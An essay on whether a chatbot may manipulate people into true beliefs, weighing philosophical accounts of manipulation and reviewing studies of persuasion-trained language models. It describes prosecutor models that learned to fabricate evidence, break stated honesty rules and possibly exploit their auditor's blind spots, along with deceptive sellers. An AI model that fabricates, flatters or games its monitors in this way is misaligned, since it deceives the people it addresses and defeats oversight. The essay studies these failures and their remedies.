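Epistemic paternalism means interfering with how people form beliefs, without their consent, to make those beliefs more accurate. In a 1991 article of that name, Alvin Goldman gave the example of judges, who often keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors tend to give them too much weight. Nobody asks the jurors whether they would prefer to know. In a 2013 book, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argued that people can't be relied on to correct their own biases because they are overconfident in their own judgment. He would permit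 interference if it was very likely to leave some people better informed and nobody worse informed, and if other considerations, such as privacy, didn't count against it.

The courtroom example is persuasive, but few of the six means resemble it. A judge excludes evidence to protect jurors from a bias, whereas a chatbot that flatters exploits one. Rules of evidence are also public, so lawyers can challenge them and legislators can change them, but a patient doesn't know which of her weaknesses a chatbot has learned to use. Withholding information also restricts what people can find out. The chosen framing is less restrictive, because the patient can still look up how many people have severe reactions.

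### Nudges as reasons

Framing is a type of *nudge*, a way of presenting a choice that makes people more likely to pick one option without removing the others. Nudges can also affect beliefs. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy (2017) defends "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to genuine evidence. One of these is to choose the messenger carefully. In a study that Levy cites, corrections of myths about President Obama's health reform worked on both liberals and conservatives when they came from Republicans. Levy thinks listeners are right to respond this way, because people seldom support a claim they wish were false unless the evidence for it is good. The chatbot could similarly quote a doctor who used to oppose the measles vaccine.

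Levy, in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, extends this defence to well-designed nudges in general, arguing that they give people reasons. For example, an employer who enrols staff in a pension by default is implicitly recommending it. A frame might work the same way. A doctor who says that 999,999 doses in a million cause no severe reaction lets the patient know that she considers the vaccine safe, and a doctor's opinion is evidence.

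In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Grundmann replies that people often stick with a default because changing it takes effort, not because they see it as advice. He adds that many nudges rely on reactions that have nothing to do with reasons, such as voting for the most likeable candidate.

Another problem with Levy's defence is that it would justify flattery by a trained chatbot. A frame is evidence that the vaccine is safe only if the chatbot would have framed the figures differently had the vaccine been dangerous. A chatbot trained with a truth-directed reward might well have done so, as long as the training labels were right. But it would also have used flattery to steer the patient away from a dangerous vaccine, so by the same reasoning its compliments are evidence too. The test should be whether she takes the message as a recommendation that she can weigh. She might take a frame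 that way, but a compliment works best when she doesn't think about why the chatbot is giving it.

### No neutral presentation

Another defence of framing is that nobody can avoid it. The doctor has to state the risk in some form, and even if she gives it both ways, one has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a passenger in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the car just before the door closes.

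The story shows that an influence can be unavoidable and still be wrong when someone directs it deliberately. However, the doctor isn't harming a rival. Any wording the doctor uses will affect the patient, so choosing the one that leaves her with the more accurate belief doesn't make her less rational than she would have been. This is a good defence of framing, particularly if the doctor also gives the figure the other way round. It doesn't justify the other dubious means, because a chatbot can easily avoid flattering people or inventing surveys.

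The case for nudging also depends on how badly people respond to plain evidence. In 2017, Levy described studies of a *backfire effect*, in which corrections strengthened the false beliefs they were meant to weaken. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no backfire. Costello and colleagues' conversations about conspiracy theories, which changed minds mainly through facts, also suggest that people respond to evidence. Levy's position doesn't rest entirely on the older studies. In *Nudges to reason* (2017), he says he isn't committed to the view that the backfire effect explains people's trouble with evidence. Still, the better people respond to plain evidence, the harder it is to justify persuading them in any other way.

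### Respect for the patient's judgment

Manipulation may fail to respect someone even when it benefits them. Levy, who defends nudges, explains the objection that people owe one another a kind of respect because they can reason, and that they show it by offering reasons. Renzo adds that a well-meaning manipulator who shares a person's goal may still impose it on them by not leaving them free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

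Many medical ethicists hold that manipulation undermines informed consent. If they are right, a patient who is manipulated into a true belief about a vaccine could ask for it because of that belief and still not have validly consented.

Sarah Buss gives the best reply. She argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices and that much of it is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Manipulation can even support a person's own decisions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Similarly, a patient who wants the vaccine but panics at the sight of needles might ask the chatbot to use any honest means to persuade her to get it.

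This reply is convincing for people who have already made a decision and want help acting on it. But the patient in the example hasn't decided anything. She asked whether a claim was true, and flattery interferes with her ability to judge that. Even the friend would have done better to help without manipulation, if that was possible.

### True belief without knowledge

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks why knowledge is worth more than true opinion, since someone who merely has the right opinion about the road to Larissa will get there as surely as someone who knows the way. He answers that true opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, which were so lifelike that they ran away unless tied down. People tie down a true opinion by working out why it is true.

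The flattered patient has no reasons to tie her belief down. When a friend sends her an alarming article about vaccines, she can't say what is wrong with it, and she may go back to 40%. If Socrates is right, beliefs produced by flattery should fade sooner than those produced by evidence. The effect of Costello and colleagues' fact-based conversations lasted at least two months, which is consistent with this prediction, but the experiment had no flattered group for comparison.

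Grundmann argues that manipulation can produce knowledge. Suppose a charismatic party leader has committed murder, and his followers refuse to believe it despite overwhelming evidence. Alicia, who handles public relations for the court, knows he is guilty. She frames the story of the trial to make him look suspicious and selects unflattering photographs. Mia, one of his followers, comes to dislike him and so comes to believe he is guilty.

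Grundmann argues that Mia may now know he is guilty. On the theory he adopts, a true belief is knowledge if the method that produced it could not easily have produced a false one. Dislike is an unreliable guide to guilt, but Grundmann counts Alicia as part of the method. He compares this to reading a clock. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the right moment gets the time right but doesn't know it, while someone reading a working clock knows the time, even though both do the same thing. Mia's belief could not easily have been false if Alicia knows the facts, wants Mia to believe the truth, and steers her systematically.

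Grundmann's conclusion depends on two disputed assumptions: that knowledge requires only this kind of safety, and that a method can include another person. Many philosophers think a person must also have good evidence, or deserve some credit for being right. Grundmann accepts in a footnote that the person must also have no unanswered evidence against the belief. A hesitant patient usually has some, such as an article she has read or a relative's story. An explanation could answer this evidence, but flattery doesn't, so a patient persuaded by flattery may not know that the vaccine is safe even by Grundmann's standard.

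### Indoctrination with true content

Teachers can indoctrinate pupils even when what they teach is true. In a 1964 essay, the philosopher of education Thomas Green argued that teachers who want pupils to reach the right answer, but don't care whether they reach it for good reasons, are indoctrinating them. Ivan Snook similarly defined indoctrination in 1972 as teaching people something with the intention that they believe it regardless of the evidence. A pupil who has learned by repetition that the Earth goes round the Sun, but can't say why anyone thinks so, has been poorly educated even though the belief is correct.

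Green's description closely fits an outcome-only reward. But parents also have to start this way, teaching small children not to touch the stove long before the children can follow an argument about burns. Philosophers such as Harvey Siegel answer that this needn't be indoctrination if adults give reasons as soon as children can understand them, and help them learn to judge reasons for themselves. An adult patient can already understand the figures, so this defense doesn't justify the chatbot withholding them.

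Grundmann's better reply is that nudging, unlike indoctrination, leaves people able to revise a belief when they get new evidence. That is true of a single compliment, but people may consult the same system every day for years, and if it answers each new doubt with more flattery, they will get little practice at judging evidence. Fratantonio thinks strong forms of epistemic paternalism may give people true beliefs and even knowledge, but expects that they won't make people better thinkers overall.

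Education may also work better than its critics assume. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, Gigerenzer (2015) objects to justifying nudges by claiming that people are irrational, because this wrongly suggests that they can't be educated. In his own research, he teaches people to understand risks as absolute numbers, such as one in a million. A patient who learns this can also use it to judge the next vaccine.

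### Trust, and persuaders who are wrong

A patient who discovers that a chatbot invented a survey to persuade her has good reason to doubt everything else it told her, including the accurate figures. Suppose the invented survey would persuade 30 of every 100 hesitant patients, and plain evidence would persuade 20. If more than 10 of those 30 found out and changed their minds back, plain evidence would have persuaded more people in the end. Other patients who heard about the survey might also stop trusting the medical practice.

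Deception isn't justified just because most people would never find out, since that shows only that the deceiver can get away with it. Jones and colleagues' participants did go on trusting an unreliable adviser when nobody told them the right answers. But secrecy is harder for a chatbot to maintain than for a doctor who misleads one patient, because the chatbot uses the same methods on thousands of people, and some of them will check. The true story and the framing don't depend on secrecy, since a doctor could openly admit to having chosen them for their effect.

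Manipulation also relies on the persuader being right, because a compliment, unlike an argument, gives the patient no chance to spot a mistake. The best reply is that the patient can be wrong too, and the evidence for the measles vaccine is so strong that the chatbot is much less likely to be wrong about it than she is.

This is a fair point about measles. As a general policy, however, it would let a persuader manipulate people whenever it was confident, and people and institutions can be just as confident when they are wrong. The World Health Organization, which had far more expertise than most of its audience, denied early in the pandemic that COVID-19 was airborne. Allowing manipulation only for well-established claims would reduce the danger, but someone would still have to decide which claims those are.

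### Plato and Augustine on eloquence

Philosophers have argued about similar cases since antiquity. In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that he has often used rhetoric alone to persuade sick people to take their medicine after a doctor had failed. Socrates objects that such rhetoric produces belief without knowledge.

In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates says a good speaker must know the truth about his subject and understand different kinds of souls, so that he can adapt his speech to each. A speaker who doesn't know the truth may be like a man who praises a donkey as a fine horse for war when neither he nor his audience knows what a horse is. A chatbot trained on people's reactions may become very good at adapting its speech while relying on a label for what is true, rather than the knowledge Socrates wanted. Socrates also observes that knowing the truth makes someone a better deceiver,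 because it takes knowledge to lead people astray in small, plausible steps. Requiring speakers to know the truth therefore protects listeners from a speaker's ignorance but not from dishonesty.

Augustine, who taught rhetoric before he became a bishop, points out in the last book of *On Christian Doctrine*, finished in the 420s, that eloquence can serve both truth and falsehood. He thinks giving it up would put the truth at a disadvantage, and asks why liars should be brief, clear and moving while those who defend the truth send their audience to sleep. Scott Alexander made the same observation but concluded that defenders of the truth shouldn't rely on rhetoric.

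Both can be right, because Augustine is thinking of a debate in which the other side is already eloquent. A patient who has seen frightening videos about vaccines may need to hear something equally vivid before the figures mean anything to her. But Augustine didn't think defending the truth justified lying. He wrote two works against lying, one of which rejects it even as a means of exposing heretics. He would have allowed the true story but condemned the invented survey and the false trial.

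### Where the accounts agree and part

The table applies each account of manipulation to the six means.

| Means | Subverts reason | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states | Disregards whether reasons are visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain evidence | No | No | No | Depends on why the persuader chose it |
| Vivid true story | Only if it crowds out the figures | Usually not | Only if the fear exceeds the danger | Depends on why the persuader chose it |
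| Chosen framing | Disputed between Levy and Grundmann | Yes | Only if it distorts her sense of the risk | Depends on why the persuader chose it |
| Flattery | Yes | Only if she doesn't notice it | Yes, if the persuader thinks it undeserved or irrelevant | Yes |
| Invented consensus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four accounts count the invented consensus and the false evidence as manipulation, and the arguments for permitting manipulation do little to excuse them. A chatbot can present a risk without inventing a survey, and a made-up trial gives the patient no genuine reason for her belief. These tactics might be justified only if the chatbot had no honest way to prevent a grave harm, but it could have shown her the real figures.

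People disagree more about whether flattery is wrong than about whether it is manipulation. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks manipulation isn't typically bad, because so much of it eases awkward situations. Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. Lying to a patient about evidence plausibly violates such a right, but it is less clear that complimenting her does. The case against flattery is strongest when the patient is about to consent to treatment because of it.

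The story and the framing are the hardest to judge, and the message alone isn't enough to judge them by. Either is hard to object to if the patient ends up with a realistic sense of both risks and can easily get the full figures. But the same story becomes manipulative if the chatbot tells it to keep her from asking for those figures.

Plain evidence is manipulative only on Klenk's account, and only if the persuader didn't care whether the evidence showed the patient any reasons. She would have little to complain about, since everything she heard was accurate and relevant. But if the developer had rewarded the chatbot only for the outcome, she would have been lucky to get evidence, because the chatbot would have flattered her instead if flattery had worked better in training.

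## Limiting the means as well as rewarding the result

A developer who doesn't want a chatbot to flatter people or invent surveys can judge its methods during training as well as its results. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated courtroom. They trained language models to act as prosecutors, first rewarding them only for moving a juror toward conviction and then trying several ways of limiting how they argued.

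### Prosecutors that invent evidence

The 1,221 cases come from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and date from 1674 to 1913. Each has a short summary and a numbered list of evidence, such as what a constable found in a back room. Only the prosecutor saw this list. In each of three rounds, the prosecutor made an argument and the juror replied with a probability of guilt. The prosecutors were Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the juror was a larger Qwen model. In one version, the juror started at 50%. In the other, Wei and colleagues told it to be stubborn and start at 10%.

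Fabrication is easier to identify with the closed list than in an open conversation. If a prosecutor presents a witness or document that is in neither the list nor the summary, the prosecutor has invented it.

The first reward was the rise in the juror's probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. After 100 training steps, the average belief shift with the stubborn juror rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The prosecutors also went from about one invented claim per game to more than six, despite instructions in their prompt to be honest about what they presented.

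In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor began with mostly real evidence, which brought the juror's estimate of the probability of guilt to 45%. It then cited a handwritten confession and a timestamped surveillance video from a public house, neither of which was in the evidence. The latest trials in the collection took place in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

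After training, prosecutors facing the neutral juror fabricated evidence in 73% of games, and those facing the stubborn juror did so in nearly all games. The behaviour also carried over to two tasks the models had not trained on, in which they played a house seller and a nutritionist advising a patient.

Wei and colleagues had another model, the auditor, check each argument for 42 persuasion strategies, 31 permitted and 11 forbidden. Some forbidden strategies distort the facts, for example by inventing or misrepresenting evidence. Others coerce the juror, for example by dictating what probability to report or claiming the court's authority. Training on belief shift alone increased the average number of forbidden strategies per game by more than 25%.

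The researchers analysed 8,800 sets of arguments, adjusting for the strength of each case and for differences between models and prompts. Misrepresentation, dictating the juror's belief and inventing evidence were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final belief in guilt, but so were some permitted ones, including logical argument. These correlations don't prove that any one strategy moved the juror. They do suggest that honest and dishonest arguments could both earn a high reward, so training could favour whichever the model found first.

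### Four remedies

Wei and colleagues tried telling the prosecutors which strategies to avoid, showing them clean examples, penalising forbidden strategies and teaching them to recognise fabrications. The table shows how much the first three reduced the number of forbidden strategies per game.

| Remedy | When measured | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt listing permitted and forbidden strategies | Before reinforcement learning | 6.2% | 13.8% |
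| Prompt and the model's own clean examples | Before reinforcement learning | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Prompt and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Before reinforcement learning | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| Prompt and penalty | After 200 steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Prompt, GPT-5.4-mini examples and penalty | After 200 steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

The prompt and the examples helped at first, but most of the benefit disappeared once the models trained on belief shift alone. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples still behaved somewhat better than the others. In one game, a model playing a prosecutor named the forbidden strategies in its private reasoning and wrote that it would make no false claims, but then quoted a nonexistent letter in its argument.

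The penalty lasted because it changed what training rewarded. It reduced coercion more than distortion. A prosecutor can drop a phrase like "I urge you to update your belief" without losing much, but an invented confession may be the strongest part of its case.

The idea of teaching models to recognise fabrications came from an experiment in which Wei and colleagues asked models acting as prosecutors whether claims they had invented were true. The models sometimes answered yes, and did so more often after more persuasion training. They also made more mistakes when asked during a trial. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication is hallucination, meaning that the model doesn't detect that the claim is unsupported. The answers given during a trial are weak evidence for this, and those given outside it are more informative, because a model trained to convince a juror might defend a false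 claim for the same reason it made one.

After extra training on true and false claims, the models identified fabrications almost perfectly but used about as many forbidden strategies as before. The extra training rewarded correct answers to true-or-false questions, while the main training still rewarded any argument that moved the juror. A model that can identify an invented confession still gets more reward for presenting it. The penalty reduced forbidden strategies without making the models much better at recognising fabrications. Wei and colleagues tried the extra training only with the original reward, so it might still help a model that is also penalised for fabricating.

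### What the penalty changes

The penalised reward is:

> reward = final belief in guilt − starting belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of forbidden strategies used

Suppose the juror starts at 10%. The prosecutor can rely on the real evidence or add an invented confession, which counts as one forbidden strategy. This example omits the formatting bonus, which is the same for any correctly formatted argument.

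| Case and argument | Final belief | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong case, real evidence only | 80% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Strong case, invented confession | 95% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Weak case, real evidence only | 30% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Weak case, invented confession | 95% | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The penalty makes honesty the better choice in the strong case but not in the weak one. Inventing evidence still increases the prosecutor's net reward whenever it adds more than 0.3 to the juror's belief, which is most likely when the real evidence is weak. The penalty also applies once per kind of strategy, not once per claim, so a prosecutor that has invented a confession can also invent a witness without further penalty.

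A penalty above 1 would close this gap if the auditor never made mistakes, because no argument can gain more than 1 in belief. But suppose the auditor catches a share d of arguments that use a forbidden strategy and wrongly flags a share f of clean ones. Cheating then pays if:

> extra belief shift > penalty × (d − f)

If the auditor catches 80% of fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of honest arguments, a penalty of 0.3 deters only fabrications that add less than 0.225 to the reward. A penalty of 1 deters those that add less than 0.75, but each false alarm then takes a full point from an honest argument. The policy might respond by avoiding anything the auditor tends to flag by mistake, including good arguments.

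The prosecutors became less persuasive when training limited their methods. With the penalty and no clean examples, training increased the belief shift by about 27% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger one. Without the penalty or the list of strategies, the increases were about 76% and 132%. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's examples recovered part of the loss, with increases of 31% and 48.5%. Some of the lost persuasiveness had come from made-up evidence, so not all of the difference is a real drawback.

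### How far the courtroom results apply

The prosecutors earned the same reward for convicting an innocent person as for convicting a guilty one, so these results don't show how often a reward for moving people toward true beliefs would lead to fabrication. They do show that a model rewarded only for the outcome may learn to fabricate.

The juror was also unusually easy to deceive. Wei and colleagues told it that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A person would probably have questioned the surveillance video. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much inventing evidence helps a prosecutor, although someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often can't check its claims either. The prosecutors were small models. A 14-billion-parameter version behaved similarly, but the researchers did not test much larger ones.

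Adding a penalty means adding a second certifier, since one decides which answer is true and another, the auditor, decides which methods are acceptable. To check the auditor, Wei and colleagues had computer science PhD students review its verdicts on 30 games. The students agreed with 95% of the verdicts, or 91% for the six strategies the models used most. They may have been more likely to agree because they were reviewing the auditor's answers instead of labelling the arguments from scratch.

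The same auditing method imposed the penalty and measured the improvements in the table, so some of those improvements may reflect prosecutors that learned what the auditor misses. The auditor is instructed to count an invented claim only if it adds something specific, such as a named person, a document or a date, and to let doubtful claims pass. A prosecutor that learned to be vague could therefore keep inventing evidence. A separate auditor, or people who hadn't seen the first one's verdicts, could check for this.

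The list also doesn't forbid leaving things out. After training with the penalty, a prosecutor argued the case of the sailor's bag again and brought the juror to 82% in two rounds. Wei and colleagues print both arguments, which contain no invented notes or videos but omit testimony that might have helped the defence: one defendant's wife said she had carried the bag into the front room herself. Similarly, when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate about conspiracy theories, much of the persuasion that remained was paltering.

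### Combining the penalty with a truth-directed reward

To use the penalty in training for true beliefs, a developer could subtract it from the truth-directed reward:

> reward = b_after(y) − b_before(y) − penalty × number of forbidden strategies used

If the defendant in the weak case is innocent, the truth label y is "innocent", and an invented confession lowers the juror's confidence in that label from 90% to 5%. With a penalty of 0.3, the reward is −0.85 − 0.30 = −1.15. The truth-directed reward already discourages this lie, and the penalty adds little.

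If the defendant is guilty, the invented confession earns +0.55 and the honest argument only +0.20, so the system still learns to fabricate evidence against guilty people. In this combination, the penalty is mainly meant to prevent manipulation toward truth, and 0.3 is too small for that when honest evidence persuades people poorly. A developer would have to set the penalty higher than the most reward a forbidden method could add, after allowing for the auditor's mistakes.

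The penalty would also make wrong truth labels easier to spot, because a system that can't invent evidence will struggle to argue for them.

Wei and colleagues tested the penalty with a position-directed reward. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the other half of the combination, a truth-directed reward with no limit on methods.

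### Penalising false beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues measure deception by its effect on the listener. In their main training task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Five facts about the house are either true or false, such as whether it has a garage, and a language model estimates what the buyer believes about each one. Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is:

> (number of wrong beliefs after the conversation − number before) ÷ number of statements by the seller

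For example, if a buyer starts with two wrong beliefs and three honest statements from the seller correct both, the score is (0 − 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.67. A negative score means the buyer has moved closer to the truth, so penalising belief misalignment works much like a truth-directed reward for several facts at once. But because the score is divided by the number of statements, a seller who has misled the buyer can reduce the penalty by adding statements that change nothing.

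Belief misalignment matched people's judgments of deception better than four alternatives, including a count of false statements. Its correlation with 20 people's ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the alternatives. It can also detect paltering. In one conversation, a charity worker said nothing that the automated judge classed as deceptive, but avoided discussing the charity's weaknesses and left a donor with false beliefs about it. The count of deceptive statements was therefore zero, but belief misalignment was clearly positive.

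The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with several rewards and training methods. Lower scores for belief misalignment are better.

| Model playing the seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained against misalignment only, same method | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Trained for both, same method | 0.41 | 0.29 |
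| Trained against misalignment only, best method | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report the fall from 0.49 to 0.11 as a 77.6% reduction in deception, but that percentage depends on the scale, which they adjusted to run from 0 to 1. The original scores on this task mostly ranged from −1 to 0.5. If the adjustment simply stretched that range, a conversation that changed no beliefs would score about 0.67. The standard model would then already have moved buyers closer to the truth on average. Training would have made their beliefs more accurate still, which is a good result but different from removing three quarters of the deception.

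Adding the task reward to the penalty made little difference to either score. The trained models earned less task reward than the standard one, but so did the model trained only for task reward, so honesty may not have caused the drop. Asking for honesty was unreliable. A larger Llama model scored 0.67 with no special instruction and 0.75 when told to be honest.

A penalty based on belief can't prevent manipulation toward truth, as a hypothetical example from Abdulhai and colleagues shows. Suppose a small house has many bedrooms, and the seller lies that it is big. The buyer correctly infers that it has many bedrooms, so the lie has made her more accurate about the feature she cares about most. The researchers kept such connections between facts out of their experiments, but they are common in ordinary conversations.

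The belief misalignment penalty detects misleading omissions that Wei and colleagues' list does not penalise, but it may reward a helpful lie that the list would penalise. Because the two penalties measure different things, a developer could use both, which would make their weaknesses harder for a policy to exploit.

### Which methods to penalise

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish *outcome harm*, which comes from what a person ends up believing or doing, from *process harm*, the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to decide for themselves. On this view, manipulating someone into a true belief still harms them.

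They argue for limiting how AI persuades people, partly because the outcomes depend so much on circumstances. Advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight, whereas people widely agree that manipulation is wrong. They also expect limits on manipulation to prevent many bad outcomes, since manipulated people make worse choices. When they wrote in 2024, AI companies' policies mostly targeted outcomes, for example by banning content that encourages self-harm.

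The law they cite also depends partly on outcomes. The European Parliament's 2023 text for the EU AI Act banned manipulative techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that flattered a patient into a correct belief about vaccines would probably have fallen outside that ban.

El-Sayed and colleagues group persuasive methods into six mechanisms and rank them by risk of process harm. Deception and openly manipulative strategies, such as threats and gaslighting, rank highest, followed by anthropomorphism, building trust and rapport, and altering how choices appear. Personalisation ranks lowest. They call the ranking inexact and invite others to challenge it.

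Their map and Wei and colleagues' list treat the six ways of persuading the vaccine patient quite differently:

| Means | Wei and colleagues | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain evidence | Permitted | Rational persuasion, with no process harm |
| Vivid true story | Permitted as storytelling | A concern if it works by stirring up fear |
| Chosen framing | Permitted as framing | Intermediate risk |
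| Flattery | Permitted as complimenting | Intermediate risk |
| Invented consensus | Forbidden as false information | Higher risk |
| False evidence | Forbidden as false information | Higher risk |

The two teams agree about invented facts but differ on framing, flattery and *anchoring*, which uses an initial figure to influence later judgments. Wei and colleagues permit anchoring, exploiting confirmation bias, putting someone under time pressure, and *priming*, which they describe as often working unconsciously. A system trained with their penalty would therefore lose reward for inventing a survey but not for flattering the patient. If flattery persuaded her, the penalty might make it more common, because training would favor effective methods that aren't penalized.

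Penalising everything on El-Sayed and colleagues' map would penalise politeness and remembering what a user said earlier, which can help a system manipulate people but are usually harmless. Someone has to decide when a compliment or a way of framing an issue becomes manipulative, and the philosophers who have tried don't agree. So there is no agreed list of methods to forbid, even though manipulation is widely considered wrong. A developer could start by penalising invented evidence, threats and impersonation, which nearly every account of manipulation condemns, and publish its reasons for adding anything else.

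El-Sayed and colleagues suggest training classifiers to recognise manipulative methods, then using those classifiers as reward models. Jigsaw, a Google unit, had already built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and setting groups against each other. If people rated the messages instead, they might miss manipulation, which often works unnoticed, or even prefer it. Raters would do better if they knew the definition of manipulation they were applying and were not the people being persuaded.

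### Removing the opportunity

A restricted format can prevent some methods of persuasion without an auditor having to catch them. For example, HD-RL's hints can't state a verdict, though their wording can still imply one. In the courtroom, a developer could let the prosecutor only select evidence items by number and have an ordinary program print their text. The prosecutor then couldn't invent a confession, even if that would raise its reward. It could still leave out evidence that helped the defence, so the program might also have to print the defence's strongest item.

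Restricted formats work best when someone has already collected the relevant evidence. A chatbot that answers questions about anything can't choose from a fixed list, though it could quote from documents that a program retrieves and checks. Restrictions also make a system less useful in conversation. If a patient has an unusual worry about a vaccine, there may be no prepared item that answers it.

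### A rule against making errors worse

Another option is to stop rewarding changes in belief and set a minimum standard instead. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a constraint called *Epistemic Integrity*, which would prohibit a system from making people's factual errors worse:

> expected error after an interaction ≤ error before it, for each relevant belief

The relevant beliefs are those that shape what a person wants, such as the vaccine patient's belief about safety. The constraint covers factual errors but not moral disagreements. Kanwal and Tran allow a system to correct errors when reliable evidence is available but don't require it to. They propose the constraint but have not tested it.

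Suppose a developer measures error as the squared difference between a person's confidence and what the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 60% and the person starts at 50%, the error is 0.01. A system that pushes them to 90% raises the error to 0.09 and breaks the rule, even though the person has moved in the right direction. The linear truth-directed reward encourages such pushes.

Unlike a penalty, the constraint can't be outweighed by a large enough gain. It also gives a system no reason to look for more powerful ways to change minds, because leaving someone's beliefs alone always satisfies it. This removes much of the pressure toward manipulation, but it also gives up the benefit that a truth-directed reward is meant to provide. A chatbot could satisfy the constraint by never correcting anyone, and it would have a good reason to do so if its developer also rewarded it for users'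 approval.

The rule allows the AI to manipulate people toward true beliefs. Flattery that raises the patient's confidence in the vaccine's safety from 40% to 80% reduces her error. An invented survey has the same effect on that belief, but also gives her a false belief about what doctors think. The constraint would prevent this only if the developer measured that belief too, and nobody can measure everything a conversation might change.

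The timing of the measurements also matters. A good explanation of why Venus is hotter than Mercury might begin by admitting that Mercury gets more sunlight, which could briefly make the listener doubt the claim more. If the rule applies after every message, as it seems to under Kanwal and Tran's formula when each message counts as a step, it could forbid this honest opening. Applying the rule to whole conversations would allow the explanation, but also any deception that the system corrected before the end.

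Kanwal and Tran suggest other constraints that come closer to limiting the means. One caps how far and how fast a system may change a person's preferences, compared with a baseline such as a human tutor. Another requires that the person would still endorse the interaction later. A developer could adapt the second to beliefs by telling people afterwards which methods the system used and asking whether they object. The patient might not mind that the chatbot chose a vivid story, but she would probably object to an invented survey.
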